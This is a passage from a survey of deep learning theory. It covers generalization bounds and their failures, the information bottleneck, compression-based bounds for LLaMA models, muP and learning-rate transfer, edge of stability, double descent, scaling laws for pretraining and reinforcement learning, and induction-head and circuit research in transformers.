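- on a training example with its noise reversed, 4 from the signal − 32 from the noise = −28

The noise adds 32 on a training example because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise. A new example's noise is unrelated to the weights and contributes almost nothing, so the classifier generalizes well. But it gets every training example wrong if someone flips the sign of the noise.

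The flipped training set is as likely as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small fraction of possible training sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. The remaining sets therefore still include one on which some classifier has an error of 1, even though its true error is almost 0. The bound's penalty has to cover this gap, so it is close to 1 and the bound is vacuous. Restricting the class to classifiers that training actually produces does not help, even though they all have a tiny true error.

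Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to distinguish points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them, because its decision boundary bulged around the training points. They conjectured that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny irregularities, which hardly affect accuracy on new examples but prevent uniform convergence from explaining why the networks generalize.

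Both data sets were artificial, so the theorem shows that uniform convergence can fail, not that it fails for every practical network. It also leaves open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularization, and it does not apply to bounds that only limit how far the true error exceeds the training error. But such one-sided bounds are hard to obtain, and Nagarajan and Kolter showed that existing PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually one-sided, also become nearly vacuous in their examples.

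### The information bottleneck and flat minima

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tried to explain generalization by what happens during training. They estimated how much information the activations in each layer of a small network carried about the input and about the correct label. Both quantities rose early in training, but information about the input then fell during a much longer second phase. They argued that the network generalized because it discarded irrelevant detail in this compression phase, and that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent drove the compression.

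Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported that networks go through a compression phase during training, in which hidden layers lose information about the input, and they argued that this phase helps networks generalize. Their networks used tanh units, whose output flattens out at −1 and 1. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, repeated the measurements with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, and the compression phase disappeared. This is partly because researchers estimate information by sorting activations into bins. As the weights grow during training, tanh outputs pile up near −1 and 1 and fall into the outermost bins, so the estimate drops. ReLU outputs have no upper limit and do not pile up in this way.

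Saxe and colleagues also found compression when they trained without any randomness in the gradient steps, and they found networks that generalized without compressing. The original claim depended on saturating activation functions, which leading image classifiers had already abandoned, since AlexNet used ReLU units in 2012. A weaker version of the claim may survive, because Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found some compression without saturating units when they adjusted the bins used to estimate information to the range of the activations. But the amount of compression varied greatly with the starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalization.

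Another theory was that networks generalize when training ends in a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the error. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that flatness depends on how the network is parameterized. In a network that computes w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves every output, and therefore generalization, unchanged. With squared error, however, the curvature along w₂ becomes 100 times as large, so rescaling the weights can make a flat minimum look sharp.

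The objection refutes the claim that curvature determines generalization, but flatness may still be useful evidence about the solutions that training normally finds. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) accepts the objection but argues that flatness and generalization are still connected, partly because flatter solutions are easier to compress.

### The case for PAC-Bayes bounds

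Compression is central to Wilson's broader argument that deep learning never required a new theory of generalization. The older bounds penalize the size of the whole class. PAC-Bayes and countable-hypothesis bounds, which are also decades old, instead penalize the particular network that training finds. Before seeing the data, one gives each possible network h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. For error rates, the penalty is then

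penalty = √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

If all N candidates have equal weight, this is the formula from the beginning of the section. One can instead give more weight to networks with short descriptions. Then, for a network that compresses to a file of C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most about 0.69 × C, plus a small correction. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from a single network to a probability distribution over networks.

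A bound based on compressed size can be useful even for a network with millions of parameters, as long as the network compresses well. Such a bound is also consistent with the random-label experiments, because a network that has memorized random labels must encode them and so cannot be compressed to a small file. Wilson cites a 2022 bound that guarantees, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

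He also argues that neural networks are not the only models that can fit pure noise yet generalize well on structured data. A polynomial with very many terms can do both if its training favours the lower-order terms. Gaussian processes, an older statistical method, give the same result in the experiment with partly random labels. He says double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as models grow, is not unique to neural networks either.

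Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these bounds leave the main question open. The bounds are tight only if the networks that fit the data compress well under the chosen weighting, which is an assumption about the data. Simplicity also has no neutral measure, because a description that is short in one encoding can be long in another. The classical theorems linked the simplicity of a class to a small gap without any such assumption.

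This seems right as a point about explanation, but the bounds still hold as guarantees. Anyone can compress a trained network, measure the file and compute the bound. The calculation does not explain why training finds compressible networks, or show whether it will still do so with the next architecture. Wilson himself writes that the field is at an early stage in understanding how scale and other factors produce this preference.

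### Bounds for language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) gave the first bounds of this kind for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. To make the compressed model small enough, they trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 by varying only a small set of numbers. The bound guaranteed a score of 12.12 bits per token, where lower is better and guessing uniformly among all tokens scores 15.62.

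That bound is better than guessing, but the compressed model was poor and often wrote ungrammatical text. It scored 10.53 bits on new text, compared with 4.35 for the same architecture trained normally. For the normal model, the bound was 70.76 bits and therefore vacuous, so the guarantee did not cover the kind of model people use. This fits Nagarajan and Kolter's conjecture that bounds succeed on modified networks because the modification removes the tiny irregularities.

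Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, largely solved this problem. The earlier work had counted each document as one example, because the tokens within a document depend on one another. The new theorem allows for this dependence and counts every token, which raised m to 1.2 trillion for one of the data sets. With so many examples, a much larger file is affordable. The researchers took existing LLaMA 2 models with the weights rounded to 2 bits each, and obtained these guarantees:

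| Model | Bits per token, at most | Next-token error, at most |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion parameters | 4.28 | 47.50% |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion parameters | 4.51 | 47.85% |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion parameters | 6.39 | 58.26% |
| Guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

These models write good text, so the result is strong evidence against the view that language models only memorize. Simple word statistics would not give such bounds either. On another data set, the bound for GPT-2 was 7.6 bits, while the best bound for a model that predicts each token from the frequencies of short sequences was 10.5 bits. In a separate experiment, the researchers compressed networks more and more heavily, and the networks lost random sequences of numbers much sooner than sequences with a pattern, as the theory predicts.

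The guarantee covers only how well the model would do if the next token were drawn again in contexts that occur in the data, not how well it would do in new contexts. The researchers respond that many different tokens could follow most contexts, so a model cannot do well by memorization alone.

The bounds also rank the LLaMA models in the wrong order, giving the largest the weakest guarantee even though larger models generally predict text better. This happens because the bound loosens as the compressed model gets larger. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 billion bits, which adds roughly 20 percentage points to the bound on its next-token error. The model with 7 billion parameters adds only about 6 points. In the 2023 experiments, however, larger models had slightly better bounds in bits per token. Whether larger models get better or worse bounds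 therefore depends on how one compresses them, and these bounds cannot yet explain why larger language models perform better.

Chat versions of LLaMA 2 had looser generalization bounds than the base models, because training for dialogue made them worse at predicting ordinary text. Developers accept worse prediction in exchange for more helpful answers. A bound on next-token prediction does not measure whether those answers are correct or whether the model will refuse a harmful request.

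## Theories that kept predicting as models changed, 2018 to 2026

While generalization bounds were failing, other researchers pursued the narrower goal of predicting measurable quantities, such as how far the weights move or how fast the loss falls, rather than guaranteeing an error rate. Most of these predictions began with small or idealized networks, but several still hold, at least in part, for models developed after the theories appeared.

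### Infinite-width limits

Averages over very many units can behave simply even when the individual units do not, much as a gas has a definite pressure. In 2018, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler used this idea to work out how an infinitely wide network trains. With one hidden layer of N units, their network computes

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x)

where wᵢ holds the incoming weights of unit i, φ is the activation function and aᵢ is the outgoing weight. At the start the weights are random, so most of the terms cancel and the sum has a size of about √N. Dividing by √N keeps the output moderate.

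Suppose training has to change the output by 1, and every unit shifts its term by δ in the helpful direction. The output then changes by N × δ / √N = √N × δ, so δ only has to be 1/√N. With 10,000 units that is 0.01, and in the infinite limit it is zero. Since the weights barely move, the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting point. Its training then depends only on a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel:

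K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) lists how strongly each weight affects the output on x. When K is large, a training step on x also changes the output on x′. Because K never changes, theorists can calculate the whole course of training in advance.

The same fact is the theory's weakness, because a network whose hidden units do not change learns no features. Simon and colleagues note that the linear approximation often overestimates how much data a real network needs, and ordinary networks of finite width have outperformed their own kernels. The theory therefore misdescribed the networks of its own time, but it has done better on the later practice of fine-tuning pretrained language models. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that this fine-tuning is close to linear, plausibly because a pretrained model already has most of the features it needs.

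In 2018, several groups found a different limit by dividing the output by N instead of √N. The same calculation now gives N × δ / N = δ, so each unit has to shift by 1 however wide the network is, and features do change. This is called the mean-field limit because theorists track the distribution of the weights rather than individual units.

The difference also appears in small networks. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and turned towards the three directions used by the smaller network, which researchers call rich training. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell but the weights hardly moved, which they call lazy training.

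### Learning rates that transfer between sizes

For several years the mean-field theory covered only networks with one hidden layer. Yang and Hu (2021) extended it to deep networks by asking how each layer's starting weights and learning rate should change with width. They found that every scaling in which training neither stalls nor blows up either keeps features fixed during training or lets them change. The maximal update parameterization, or μP, is the scaling in which every layer's features change as fast as stable training allows.

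μP has a practical use. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and in the usual set-up the best value falls as networks get wider, so developers have to search for it again at each size. With the widely used Adam optimizer, μP instead prescribes, for the hidden layers of a network m times as wide,

learning rate = base rate / m

and the best base rate should stay the same. If a base rate of 0.004 works best at width 256, a network of width 4,096 has m = 16 and should use 0.00025. Yang and colleagues tested this on transformers in 2022. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters, carried the settings over to one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning cost 7% as much as pretraining the large model.

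Several openly documented language models used variants of μP, according to *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025), which also mentions signs of similar techniques in Llama 4 and Grok-2. Theorists have also extended μP to other optimizers and architectures, as *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) describes.

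The explanation has held up less well than the method. Hayou's *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gives the first proof that the best learning rate settles at a nonzero value as width grows, but only for networks without nonlinear units. Kosson and colleagues then checked μP's assumptions in LLaMA-type models with up to 1 billion parameters. They started from an identity:

relative change in activations = alignment ratio × relative change in weights

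The alignment ratio measures how well the weight updates line up with a layer's inputs, compared with how well the weights themselves do. μP assumes that this ratio grows with the square root of width. A layer 16 times as wide would then need relative updates a quarter the size to change its activations by the same amount. In the experiments, the assumption held only briefly. The ratio soon fell to about 1 at every width, after which wide and narrow layers needed relative updates of the same size.

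Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, turned out to provide them. Updates make the weights grow until the growth and decay balance. The relative update is then proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. μP divides η by m, but earlier researchers had found that learning rates transfer well only if λ is also multiplied by m. This leaves ηλ unchanged and so cancels μP's scaling for most of training. Kosson and colleagues concluded that μP mainly gives wide models a gentler start. They obtained much of the same benefit from a stronger warm-up, a period of small steps at the beginning of training.

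Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared μP with plain extrapolation. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. From models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters they fitted the formula

learning rate = 38.46 × N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They then trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. On two broad tests of knowledge, one English and one Chinese, the models that used the formula did better than those that used a version of μP extended to depth, weight decay and length of training. This is one team's implementation, and the formula may itself need refitting for another architecture. But where developers can afford a series of small runs, the theory may have little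 to add.

### The edge of stability

The law that the steepest curvature of the error surface, or sharpness, rises to about 2/η and stays there comes from experiments by Cohen and colleagues in 2021. The number 2/η itself comes from a much older calculation. Take a single weight w with the loss

L(w) = ½ s w²

where s is the curvature. The gradient is s × w, so one step of gradient descent gives

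new w = w − η s w = (1 − ηs) w

The weight shrinks towards the minimum only if 1 − ηs lies between −1 and 1, which means s < 2/η. With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20. Starting from w = 1:

- at s = 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, giving −0.5, 0.25, −0.125
- at s = 20, each step multiplies w by −1, and w jumps between 1 and −1 forever
- at s = 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, giving −1.5, 2.25, −3.4

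On this loss, training with too much curvature diverges. In a real network it usually does not, because the curvature depends on the other weights. If s depends on a second weight v, the loss is L = ½ s(v) w² and its gradient along v is ½ s′(v) w². Each gradient descent step therefore moves v towards lower curvature, and the step grows with w². When the curvature passes 2/η, w swings more widely, which pushes v harder towards lower curvature, and the curvature falls back. Damian and colleagues worked out this mechanism for general losses in 2022. Theorists understand less well why curvature rises to begin with. Simon and colleagues report proofs for networks without nonlinear units, but no quantitative explanation for realistic ones.

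The original experiments used full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole training set. They covered convolutional and fully connected image classifiers and a small transformer trained on Wikipedia text. Large language models are instead trained on a small sample of the data at each step, usually with an adaptive optimizer, which rescales each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients.

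In 2022, Cohen and colleagues tested adaptive optimizers. The plain sharpness no longer stopped at 2/η, but the sharpness measured after the optimizer's rescaling did level off. For Adam the threshold is

2(1 + β) / ((1 − β) η)

where β sets how much each step depends on earlier gradients. Without any such memory, β is 0 and the formula gives 2/η again. At the usual β = 0.9 it gives 38/η. There is one important difference in behaviour. Plain gradient descent cannot stay in regions where the curvature exceeds its threshold. Adam can keep moving into steeper regions because it shrinks its steps to compensate, so this law does not limit the curvature of the final model.

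Training on small batches tends to favour flatter regions, so the sharpness often settles below the threshold of 2/η. The general claim that curvature rises until the optimizer is barely stable has therefore held up better across training methods than the exact threshold. Simon and colleagues say that, for several optimizers, theorists can now model the whole path of full-batch training as smooth descent with a penalty on curvature, but that extending this to sampled data and adaptive optimizers is unfinished.

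Even a complete account would describe how networks train without explaining why they generalize. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, by a researcher who works on these dynamics and likes the programme, suggests that flatness may only accompany some more basic property of good solutions.

### Double descent

Classical statistics predicts that test error falls as a model grows, then rises as the model begins to fit noise. In 2019, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues found that error fell again in still larger models. They saw this second fall in random-feature models and small two-layer networks trained on handwritten digits, and in ensembles of decision trees. Later that year, Nakkiran and colleagues found it in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR images and in transformers trained to translate. The peak between the two falls was clearest when some training labels were wrong, and stopping training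 early often removed it.

The peak comes near the size at which the model can only just fit every training example. Linear regression shows why. Take n examples whose labels contain noise of variance σ², and fit them with p random Gaussian features, choosing the smallest weights when several solutions fit equally well. The expected test error that comes from the noise is

σ² p / (n − p − 1) for p below n − 1

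σ² n / (p − n − 1) for p above n + 1

With 100 examples, the formulas give an error from noise of about 1.0σ² for 50 features, 10σ² for 90, 11σ² for 110 and 0.11σ² for 1,000. When the number of features is close to the number of examples, there is almost no choice of solution, and the one that fits the noise needs very large weights. With many more features, small weights are enough. The formulas leave out the error from missing part of the real signal, and that error can make large models worse again.

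Large language models mostly avoid this peak during pretraining. They typically train on most of their text only once, and a model with 70 billion parameters may train on more than a trillion tokens, far more than it could fit exactly. Each new batch also tests the model on new text, so merely memorizing old batches would help little. This is consistent with the smooth loss curves developers see as models grow.

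Repeated data can bring back the problem of test loss rising midway through training before falling again. Hernandez and colleagues (2022) saw this in some runs when they trained language models on text in which a small part appeared many times. In one case, repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made an 800-million-parameter model perform only as well as one half its size, although 90% of the tokens it read were unique.

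Reinforcement learning often reuses a small set of problems. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) kept the total amount of training fixed and varied how often each mathematics problem appeared. Using each problem up to 25 times did no clear harm, but at 100 times the model overfitted. This is the classical rise in test error, and the experiment does not show whether the error would then fall again.

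### Scaling laws for pretraining

Scaling laws have affected the design of language models more than any other result in this section. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss on new text, C is the amount of compute, data or parameters, and L∞ is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. On log-log axes, the plot of L − L∞ against C is a straight line with slope −α.

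Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted such laws to transformers with up to about 1.5 billion parameters. They found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, with no floor, so ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Their fits also implied that developers with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) corrected this advice. They trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. One of their fits separates the two:

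L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The second term falls as the number of parameters N grows, and the third as the number of tokens D grows. The table applies the formula to Gopher, an existing model, and to Chinchilla, which the team trained with about the same compute to test the new advice.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
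|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Gopher was trained on too little data for its extra parameters to help much. Chinchilla, a quarter of the size, did better on nearly all of the team's tests and was much cheaper to run. Its ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb. Developers who expect heavy use now often train on far more tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer costs less per answer. Meta, for example, trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens.

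The power law still held after the correction, but the exponents for dividing the compute budget changed, largely because of how the 2020 experiments were run. Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced the earlier result and traced the gap to three details: Kaplan and colleagues had left the last layer out of their count of compute, had used a warm-up that was too long for small models, and had not tuned the optimizer separately for each size. Measuring more carefully was enough to change the advice, even though the architecture was the same.

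The constants also change with the training recipe. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes fitting a scaling law to a series of small models after the company rebuilt its pretraining methods. Meta found that the new recipe could reach the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Developers thus still rely on the form of the law in 2026, but refit the constants whenever the recipe changes.

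No theory yet reliably predicts the exponents for realistic models. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations, including the geometry of the data and the way tasks divide into common and rare skills. *thoughts on learning mechanics* argues that predicting an exponent correctly would be strong evidence for a theory, because a single exponent reflects the data, the architecture and the training algorithm together. Until a theory can do this, a scaling law is a measured regularity, and only new measurements can show where it stops holding.

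### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Pretraining laws predict loss on text. Reinforcement learning for reasoning instead aims at a pass rate, the share of problems that the model solves, and this cannot exceed 1. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

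R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6 and B = 1, the pass rate is 0.40 at C_mid, 0.56 at nine times that compute and 0.596 at 99 times.

In their main test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. A power law did worse. In one comparison, it predicted an eventual pass rate of 1.0 for a run that levelled off near 0.65. However, the team measured pass rates on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. The ceiling also depended on small choices in the training recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61.

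Tan and colleagues nevertheless fitted a power law. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics, and described the share of problems that a model fails, L, by

log L = −k(N) log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

Here k is the rate of learning, which rises with model size N but levels off towards K_max, and E(N) is a constant for each size. Coefficients fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters predicted k well for the 72-billion-parameter model. After refitting, the formula also described Llama 3 models.

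The two formulas disagree about the end of training. In the power law the failure rate keeps falling towards zero, while the S-shaped curve stops at a ceiling. Over a limited range they can be hard to tell apart. The S-shaped curve is nearly a straight line against log C around its middle, and far beyond C_mid its remaining distance from the ceiling is about

A − R ≈ (A − R₀) × (C_mid / C)^B

which is itself a power law with a floor. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a given run has come close enough to its ceiling to show it.

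In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters. They fitted the S-shaped curve and a straight line against log C to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, almost doubling the compute. The two fits matched the early steps almost equally well. After step 200, a model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning tests.

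Other results fit the middle of the curve. Meta reports that Muse Spark's pass rate on its training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps, though its announcement gives no fitted ceiling. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found the same pattern in chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters. They chose chess because it was practical to vary pretraining and reinforcement learning together. A model's loss after pretraining predicted how well it solved puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more games also improved faster. A language model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematical text behaved similarly. These results suggest a link between the scaling laws for pretraining and reinforcement learning, although both experiments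 used models far smaller than the current leading ones.

Reinforcement learning, like language modeling, seems to scale predictably, though not by one formula. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that for agents learning the game Craftax from scratch, the best model size, batch size and learning rate all followed power laws in compute. A fit made early in a run can guide the rest of that run, but it is a poor guide to other training recipes or kinds of task.

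### The case for a learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues drew many of these results together and argued that these results are the beginnings of a theory, which they call learning mechanics in reference to physics. The theory would describe how training changes a network's weights, focus on aggregate quantities such as loss and sharpness, and make numerical predictions that experiments can refute. Their evidence includes idealized networks that theorists can solve exactly, informative limits, simple empirical laws, progress in choosing training settings, and behaviour that recurs across architectures.

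They also state the discretization hypothesis, which many theorists believe but have not proved. It holds that a finite network approximates an infinite one, much as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Making the network larger would then mainly reduce the approximation error. The hypothesis would be false if being finite gave networks a general benefit that they could not get in any other way.

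The paper answers five objections:

- *Decades of work have produced no theory.* Deep learning's practical success is recent, experiments are quick, and the field now draws people from physics, mathematics and neuroscience.
- *Language models are too complicated.* A theory of one part can be useful before a theory of the whole exists, as scaling laws and μP already are.
- *Only a model's high-level behaviour matters.* Behaviour needs its own study, as psychology does, but psychology does not make physics or biology unnecessary. In this comparison, interpretability is the biology of neural networks.
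- *The secret lies in the data.* Researchers need a theory of the structure in data as well as a theory of how networks learn it.
- *AI will work out the theory first.* Simon and colleagues expect human experts to remain involved during a transition, and argue that people overseeing AI will need a theory they can understand.

The last answer depends on a forecast about AI, and the others mostly defend the attempt rather than show that it will succeed.

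LawrenceC, a writer on the forum LessWrong, made a similar criticism in *Quick Paper Review*. LawrenceC accepts that there will be some theory, but doubts that it will be broad or useful, arguing that the field has mostly explained results that were already known. The main exception is μP, which LawrenceC says can also be derived from experiments or simple toy models. Deep learning engineers had told LawrenceC that academic theory of this kind had not helped them with language models. The models that Kosson and colleagues list are evidence against the strongest version of that claim, although their own experiments support the suspicion that μP works for reasons other than its theory.

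The review's deeper objection is that learning mechanics is "far less ambitious" than interpretability. A theory of loss curves would not show which algorithm a particular network had learned. In the comments on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, LawrenceC added that theorists had responded to the failure of classical bounds by aiming for less and less until the result was uninteresting.

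The theorist Dmitry Vaintrob replied with a comparison to physics before the Second World War. Physicists then had rough heuristics, a good account of hydrogen and a few useful limits. None of these explained the sun, but they later became part of a theory that did. On this view, it is a mistake to judge each piece of deep learning theory by how much of a language model it explains. LawrenceC answered that by the 1930s physicists already knew what the sun was made of and roughly where its energy came from. Scaling laws resemble the statistical relations that astronomers had found between the mass and brightness of stars, but deep learning has only a rudimentary account of how training produces capable systems.

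Three days after the review, LawrenceC partly retracted it in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. LawrenceC had thought of μP as one brilliant person's isolated achievement, but further reading showed that it grew out of two earlier lines of work, the mean-field theory of training and research on how signals pass through random networks. The field therefore had at least one tradition that built on its own results and made predictions that experiments later confirmed.

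Despite this change of mind, LawrenceC still thought that a theory of why networks generalize, or of which features they learn, was far from established, and did not think μP's main value was for safety. The post also notes that the mean-field work does not resolve the puzzles raised by random labels and by the failure of uniform convergence. This seems right, since μP can help developers choose a learning rate equally well whether a network generalizes or memorizes its labels.

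## Small transformers, 2021 to 2023, and the large models that followed

In 2021, while theorists were studying training, researchers at the AI company Anthropic began looking for the algorithms that individual transformers had learned. They started with attention-only models of one or two layers, which were small enough that they could follow the computation through the weights. They hoped to find the same mechanisms in much larger models.

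### Induction heads

An attention layer contains several attention heads. At each position in the text, a head assigns weights to the positions read so far and copies in information from those with the highest weights. An induction head uses this to continue a pattern that has already occurred. Suppose a model has read "red blue green red" and has to predict the next token:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to each position a record of the token before it. The position of "blue" now carries the information "comes after red".
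2. At the second "red", the induction head looks for a position that carries "comes after red", and so gives a high weight to "blue".
3. The head copies "blue" and raises its score as the next token.

The induction head depends on what the previous-token head has written, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers for this. The rule works for any tokens, which gives researchers a simple way to find induction heads. They show a model N random tokens twice in a row and compute

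induction score = average over i in the second copy of a(i, i − N + 1)

where a(i, j) is the weight that the head at position i gives to position j. The position i − N + 1 holds the token that followed the current one the first time. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores of 0.87 to 0.98 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.01 for a random head.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict later text better by using earlier text. They measured it by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same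 period. One-layer models developed neither the larger gap nor induction heads until the researchers changed the attention mechanism so that a single head could match on the preceding token.

The researchers also removed heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads. They had no such tests for their largest models, and graded their own evidence accordingly:

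| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, process each position separately, and nearly all practical transformers have them. Olsson and colleagues also pointed out that a third factor could explain the timing. Models might learn to combine layers in general at that moment, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at the same time.

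### Few-shot learning in larger models

In-context learning more often means few-shot learning, in which the model continues a prompt that gives several examples of a task. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the answer is "Cairo", which the model cannot copy from the prompt. Two research groups had found other heads, called function-vector heads, that seem to matter for such tasks. To identify them, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then insert the average while the model processes prompts with shuffled example answers, and check whether the correct answer becomes more likely.

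Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy, as earlier studies had found. Because some heads score highly on both measures, the researchers also removed induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads reduced accuracy substantially. The two kinds mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap widened with model size.

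The loss-based measure from 2022 gave the opposite result in models above 345 million parameters, where induction heads mattered more. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in a standard transformer, in one that gained layers during training, and in one that reuses its layers.

Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, but never the reverse. They suggested that induction might help models learn the more abstract mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a model with 1 billion parameters while leaving out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7% of the text. After 5,000 steps, the model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with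 93.7% for an ordinary model. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random gave 93.5%, so the drop did not come from having fewer tokens to learn from.

The altered model still learned tasks that require more than copying. At the end of training, it averaged 19.5% accuracy on 34 of them, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers chose examples that did not contain the answer, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. But the altered model's score on the 2022 measure got worse during training. The sudden jump that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems to reflect mostly copying. The stepping-stone idea also looks weaker, although the altered model still had a few weak induction heads and the main results come from one training run of each model.

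Researchers keep finding induction heads in new transformers. The claim that these heads drive most in-context learning holds up much better for predicting tokens late in a text than for few-shot tasks, and the evidence for it was strongest in the small models where researchers first tested it.

### One circuit across sizes and training

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues traced whole circuits, instead of single heads, for four simple tasks. They used models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training.

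In the task they examined most closely, a model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Some heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" occurs twice. A second group uses this to turn attention away from "John". Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name, and copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

The heads in these roles changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one name-mover head took on its role after 4 billion tokens and lost it at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model continued to do the task. The importance of each step in the algorithm stayed fairly stable over training and in larger models. Larger models generally used more heads and feed-forward layers for the same task.

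Unlike the larger models, the 160-million-parameter model did not use one type of repetition-detecting head. Copy-suppression heads helped the Pythia models, although earlier researchers had found that they hurt GPT-2 on the same task. Tigges and colleagues cautioned that all their models shared an architecture and training data, and that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms. Their result supports the view that findings transfer across model sizes within one family, for tasks that small models can already do.

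### Different seeds and different algorithms
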